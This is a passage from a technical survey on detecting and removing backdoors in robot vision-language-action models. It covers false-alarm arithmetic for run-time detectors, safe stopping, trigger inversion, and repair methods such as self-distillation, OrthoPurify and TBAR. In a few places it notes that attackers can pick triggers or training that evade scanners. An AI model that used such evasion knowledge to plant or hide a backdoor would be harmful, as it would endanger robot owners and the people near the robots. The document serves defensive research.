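If one in every 1,000 rollouts contains a trigger, 100,000 rollouts include 100 triggered ones. At its measured rates for GoBA, TMT would catch about 83 of these. It would also raise an alarm in 8.57% of the 99,900 clean rollouts, which is about 8,560 false alarms, so only about 1% of all alarms would be real. A robot that performs 1,000 rollouts a day would stop about 86 times a day if it stopped at every alarm. Axelsson argues that a person who receives mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms.

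The false-rejection rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Catching every GoBA rollout would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.97% to 1.15%. When the clean rollouts came from all tasks, TMT's false-rejection rate on GoBA was 0.6%, and in that setting about 14% of alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could reject only about one clean rollout in 1,200. The GoBA test appears to have included 350 clean rollouts, too few to measure such a low rate.

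TMT performs worst against GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT. On π0.5, TMT caught 87.67% of GoBA's rollouts without any false rejections. The assumed rate of one trigger per 1,000 rollouts is arbitrary and far too high for most owners, and any alarm on a model without a backdoor is false.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates when such interruptions are worthwhile for monitors that stop the robot and restart the task after predicting an ordinary failure. In its model, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded a threshold of 2.78% to 3.32%. TMT's rate for GoBA is well above that. An owner might reasonably accept more interruptions to prevent an injury than to save time, but probably not 86 a day.

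### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm can come too late to prevent harm. TMT detected DropVLA an average of 5.7 queries after the trigger appeared, or about 45 movements if the robot carries out eight per query. The gripper usually opens almost immediately, so the object would already have fallen. GoBA leaves more time because the arm still has to fetch the box. TMT detected it after an average of 0.3 queries. Both averages cover only the attacks that TMT caught.

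The robot then has to stop safely. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists three kinds of stop from an international standard: cutting the power immediately, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control while keeping the power on. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing. Cutting the power can release a load, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil should probably keep its power and its grip. The survey recommends analysing each system's hazards in advance and using fallbacks that do not rely on the failed component. Here that component is the VLA, so separate software has to stop the robot.

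Bera, TrustVLA and the industrial defence avoid many stops by erasing the trigger from the model's input image and letting the model continue. This may be enough if the trigger is a sticker. But the arm may hit a mug or a box, because the object is still on the table and no longer in the image.

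## Inspecting and repairing a suspect model

Erasing a trigger from the camera image leaves the backdoor in the weights. After an alarm, or after losing trust in a supplier, the owner's safest choice is to discard the model and fine-tune a trusted base model on trusted demonstrations. If the base model is itself suspect, the demonstrations are gone or the training costs too much, the owner can instead scan the model for a backdoor and try to remove it. None of the scanning results below comes from a VLA, and the best repair result on VLAs requires the owner to know the trigger already.

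### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of road signs into ten classes. For each class, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to every picture. It starts with a random patch and adjusts it repeatedly to lower

cost = average error for the chosen class + λ × size of the patch

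where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. In an invented example, nine classes need a patch that covers a fifth of the picture, because the patch has to hide the real sign. The tenth needs only 1%. Such a small shortcut suggests that someone trained it into the model, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger.

The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Research teams received clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. A team led by Purdue University reached an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00 in each of the 12 rounds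 for which the report lists the team's results.

Weight analysis, the faster alternative, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. For example, if a backdoor makes a model assign every triggered image to one class, the output weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum. These signs become faint in large models, and many detectors must be trained on a collection of known clean and backdoored models, which the owner of a single VLA is unlikely to have.

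Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it requires a lot of computation. In a TrojAI round on object detection, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds, partly by considering only simple patches near the objects. An attacker who knows these assumptions can choose a trigger that violates them. Another TrojAI team showed that an attacker can also train the model so that trigger inversion misses the trigger.

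Clean models also cause false alarms. A classifier whose training images show cows mostly on grass may label anything on grass a cow, and a scanner can wrongly flag this accidental shortcut as a planted backdoor.

For language models, the Purdue team searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A backdoored model given the first word of the attacker's sentence tends to complete it with high probability, even without the trigger, so the program tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word. It separated clean and backdoored models perfectly in TrojAI's language-model rounds. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The method also depends on a fixed target sentence. It might work on an OpenVLA model that always outputs the same pose, but a GoBA attack has no fixed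 sequence of action tokens to find.

### Why robot actions make the search harder

A classifier has a short list of outcomes for the search to test. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step, each with 256 bins, which allows 256⁷ (about 72 quadrillion) movements. A flow-matching model's outputs are continuous, so they have no bins to list. The owner doesn't know which movement the attacker wants, and a harmful movement may look harmless on its own because the danger depends on the situation. For example, opening the gripper is correct above a basket but dangerous above someone's foot.

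If the program instead looked for any patch that changes the robot's movements a lot, it would probably flag every model, because Lu and colleagues found such patches for VLAs that nobody had tampered with.

Robots also give slower feedback. One pass through a classifier shows how to improve the patch, but a robot may need dozens of movements before the harm appears, and each movement changes the next camera image. Testing whether a mug makes the robot fetch the wrong object requires running much of the task.

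TrojAI included two rounds on agents trained by reinforcement learning to cross a small world without stepping into lava. One team detected the backdoored agents with an AUC of at least 0.98. Its detector, trained on agents already known to be clean or backdoored, measured how strongly each part of the input affected an agent's decisions, without searching for triggers. Choosing a direction in a small world is much simpler than controlling a robot arm.

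### Searching by planning

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for triggers that consist of a series of movements. In their main tests, two simulated robots compete to reach a goal, and a backdoored robot collapses if its opponent moves in a certain way. The defender can't see the weights but has a simulator and a reward that measures how well the suspect robot is doing. Each series of opponent movements gets the score

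score = −( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … )

where r is the suspect robot's reward at each step and γ, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 1 and 1 give a score of −2.71. If the robot falls at the third step and the rewards are 1, 0 and −10, the score is 7.1, so the search continues in that direction.

The program builds a tree of possible movements and tries high-scoring branches more often. It can't list every movement, because joint commands are continuous. Instead, it sometimes picks a movement at random from the whole range, and otherwise picks one that is closer to the best movement so far than to any other it has tried. The region around the best movement shrinks as the program adds movements, so the search becomes finer in the area that seems most promising.

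The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes, over 500 random seeds. PolicyCleanse is an older method that trains a second agent to provoke the suspect agent. The last two rows concern software that controls a simulated mobile network.

| Test | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
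| Network, backdoor responds easily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random movements set off the four-legged robot's backdoor more than half the time, so that test was fairly easy. The last row is closer to what a careful attacker would build. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with different seeds. The search found no triggers in agents without a backdoor.

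They did not test VLAs, but the pose trigger in State Backdoor would be a natural target for this kind of search, because a program can vary six joint angles much as it can vary an opponent's movements. If one simulated rollout took 30 seconds, 1,000 rollouts would take a little over eight hours, which would be practical for an owner. False alarms would be a bigger problem than running time, because an unusual starting pose can make even an untampered VLA fail. A search for poses that cause failure would therefore find many even in a model with no backdoor. To find an object trigger, the simulator would also need a model of the right object.

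After finding a trigger, Plan2Cleanse can protect the robot without changing its weights. When the opponent's movement resembles a known trigger, it simulates alternative responses and picks the best. This raised the two-legged robot's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A robot without a backdoor won only 47.0%, so some of the gain may come from planning ahead rather than from stopping the attack. On the four-legged robot, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% against Plan2Cleanse's 31.3%.

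Correcting each movement required 500 simulated attempts of four steps each. A VLA that takes a tenth of a second per query would need at least 50 seconds to run these attempts one after another. This kind of planning is therefore more useful for inspecting a VLA before deployment than for correcting it during operation.

### Teaching the model with its own actions

Repair is much easier when the owner knows the trigger. The backdoored model still works normally without the trigger, so its normal behavior can serve as the target for how a repaired copy should act when the trigger is present. Besides its detector, *TMT* describes a repair method called self-distillation that uses this idea.

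The method makes two copies of the suspect model, a frozen teacher and a student that is trained. The owner sets up the same scene twice, once with the trigger and once without. The teacher sees only the trigger-free scene and chooses a chunk of movements, which the robot carries out in both scenes. This keeps the arm in the same place in both, so the images still show the same stage of the task. If the arm in the triggered scene followed separate commands, it would soon be in a different position, and the teacher's next movements would no longer fit.

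The student then trains to give the teacher's answer in both cases:

loss = average of ‖ student(clean scene) − teacher(clean scene) ‖² + ‖ student(triggered scene) − teacher(clean scene) ‖²

Suppose the model moves the hand forward by 1.0 cm in the clean scene and backward by 0.5 cm when the trigger is present. At the start, the first term is zero because the student is identical to the teacher. The second term is (−0.5 − 1.0)² = 2.25. To reduce it, training has to change the response to the trigger, while the first term penalises changes to normal behaviour.

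The researchers repaired models with three backdoors and measured how often they completed the instructed LIBERO-10 tasks:

| Backdoor | No trigger, before | Trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

The three backdoors work very differently, but after the repair, the trigger had almost no effect on the model's behavior in any of the three cases. Success without the trigger fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers call these results preliminary, and all come from simulation.

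The method doesn't need a clean model for comparison, but it needs the trigger to produce the paired scenes, so an owner with only a vague suspicion can't use it. Training with the wrong object may leave the backdoor intact, and if the attacker planted two triggers, repairing one may not affect the other. The evaluation doesn't show whether a repair done with a red mug also works for a mug of another colour.

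A run-time alarm could supply the missing information. For example, TrustVLA tries to locate the part of the image that caused its alarm, and the owner could look there for a suspicious object. On a real robot, the owner would then have to record each scene with and without that object while replaying the same commands. The owner should do this at low speed and away from people, since the arm could hit the object.

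### Removing directions from the weights

OrthoPurify doesn't need the trigger, but it does need the original weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. Yang, Zhou and colleagues developed it for models that describe images or answer questions about them (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, 2026). They subtract the original weights from the suspect ones and break the difference into its main directions. Most of these directions are less than 30 degrees from the matching directions produced by fine-tuning on clean data. In each of the six attacks they examined, one direction was more than 70 degrees away, and removing it stopped the attack.

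The owner has no clean fine-tuned model to compare with, but a rough substitute is enough. Yang and colleagues train the original weights on 64 clean samples for only eight steps. This shows where clean training is heading, although it is far from finished. They treat every direction more than 50 degrees from the clean ones as suspect and compute

repaired weights = suspect weights − ΔW D Dᵀ

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect and original weights, and the columns of D are the suspect directions. If ΔW has the single row (0.3, 0.4) and the suspect direction is (0, 1), the formula subtracts (0, 0.4). The change of 0.3 that the model needs for its ordinary task remains.

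The attack success rate, here the share of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's phrase, fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Clean fine-tuning failed in two ways: it left the backdoor in place, or it removed the backdoor along with the model's ability. TrojAI's fidelity measure penalises both:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal performance kept

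It gives the following results for two of Yang and colleagues' question-answering tests:

| Model and attack | Repair | Attack success, before → after | Answer score, before → after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, TrojVLM | Clean fine-tuning | 99.8% → 99.0% | 75.4 → 65.4 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TrojVLM | OrthoPurify | 99.8% → 0% | 75.4 → 76.7 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL, Blended | Clean fine-tuning | 97.5% → 0.2% | 83.6 → 8.7 | 0.10 |
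| Qwen3-VL, Blended | OrthoPurify | 97.5% → 0% | 83.6 → 86.0 | 1.03 |

OrthoPurify did not always preserve performance this well. Against another attack on LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the answer score from 70.2 to 61.4. Against a backdoor in the vision encoder alone, it cut the attack success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%. Yang and colleagues also tested a backdoor trained to stay close to the clean directions. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees still removed this backdoor.

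For robots, the most plausible use of OrthoPurify is against a dishonest training provider, because the customer can download the original base model. But a customer who also kept the demonstrations could train that base model on them again, which is safer. OrthoPurify would help a customer who has only a few clean samples or can't afford a full training run.

Looking for a backdoor in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model would be much less useful against INFUSE, whose backdoor is already in the downloaded base model and survives both clean fine-tuning and module resets. Subtracting that base model would leave only the user's changes, without the backdoor. Subtracting the vision-language model that the VLA was built from would leave the backdoor in the difference, but also everything the model learned about controlling robots. A few steps on 64 samples might not reveal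 which of those changes are legitimate. A newly added action head would also have no original weights to subtract.

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) strengthen the backdoor to find the direction to remove from the weights. Their method, TBAR, trains the suspect model a little further on triggered examples, with the attacker's output as the correct answer. The resulting change in the weights approximates the backdoor's direction, so they subtract a multiple of that change from the suspect model's weights. If the extra training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and the multiple is 2, the repaired weight is 0.50 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.34. They choose the multiple by testing several values on a small validation set.

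In tests on a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, TBAR reduced the success rate of the BadCLIP attack from 99.97% to 0.14%, although BadCLIP is designed to resist removal. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74.8% to 72.7%. TBAR used 1,500 triggered examples. Three methods that fine-tuned on 100,000 clean examples left the attack success rate between 74% and 99%.

When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues use trigger inversion to make a substitute. This worked well against two simpler attacks on the large model, but a patch attack still succeeded in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.14% when they used the real trigger. The inversion method can't detect BadCLIP, so this version of TBAR had no substitute trigger to use against it.

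TBAR might also work on a VLA backdoor with a specific target, such as GoBA's, because the owner could record what the robot does when the trigger is present and train on that. BadVLA would be harder to remove this way because it has no target movement to train on.

### Removing specified behaviour from a VLA

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) aims to remove a behaviour from the robot models OpenVLA and π0-fast when the owner can describe that behaviour with examples, such as grasping a red cup after a request for a blue one. The owner prepares examples of the behaviour to forget, examples of behaviour to keep, and similar scenes in which the robot should still work normally.

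Small adapters then change the most relevant layers of the vision encoder, the projector and the backbone, in that order. Training lowers the probability of the unwanted actions while keeping the model's answers and internal features on other examples close to the original. The method adjusts the gradients to reduce conflicts between these goals.

On OpenVLA with data from Open X-Embodiment, the model repaired with VLA-Forget showed unsafe or disallowed behaviour in 5% of tests designed to provoke it. Simply training the model away from the unwanted actions gave the same 5%, but task success was only 40%, compared with 78% for VLA-Forget. Changing only one part of the model left more unwanted behaviour, at 15% for the projector, 12% for the vision encoder and 8% for the backbone. The repair also reduced accuracy on behaviour that Ranjan and Polyzou wanted to keep. Their measure of lost accuracy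 was 0.21 for that behaviour and 0.88 for the behaviour they wanted to remove.

They also compressed the repaired model, as an owner might to fit it on a smaller computer. Compression rounds the weights, which can undo a small repair. If a repair changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both become 0.5. When they stored each weight in four bits, unwanted behaviour rose from 5% to 8%. Owners should therefore repeat their tests on the compressed model that the robot will use.

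Ranjan and Polyzou did not test VLA-Forget against BadVLA, GoBA or the other published VLA backdoors, and they don't claim that it erases a behaviour completely. To use it against a backdoor, the owner would need examples of the triggered behaviour, and so would again need to know the trigger.

### What each method requires

In the table, "clean reference" means trusted weights from before the tampering, and "training access" means the ability to train the model and change its weights. Most of the methods also need some clean examples.

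| Method | Needs the trigger? | Needs a clean reference? | Needs training access? | Tested on VLAs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | No | No, but some detectors learn from other clean and backdoored models | No, but usually needs the weights to compute gradients | No |
| Plan2Cleanse | No, but needs a simulator and a reward | No | No | No |
| Self-distillation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in simulation against three backdoors |
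| OrthoPurify | No | Yes, the original weights | Yes, for a few training steps and one change to the weights | No |
| TBAR | Yes, or a good reconstruction | No | Yes | No |
| VLA-Forget | Yes, if the unwanted behaviour is a backdoor | No | Yes | Yes, but not against published VLA backdoors |
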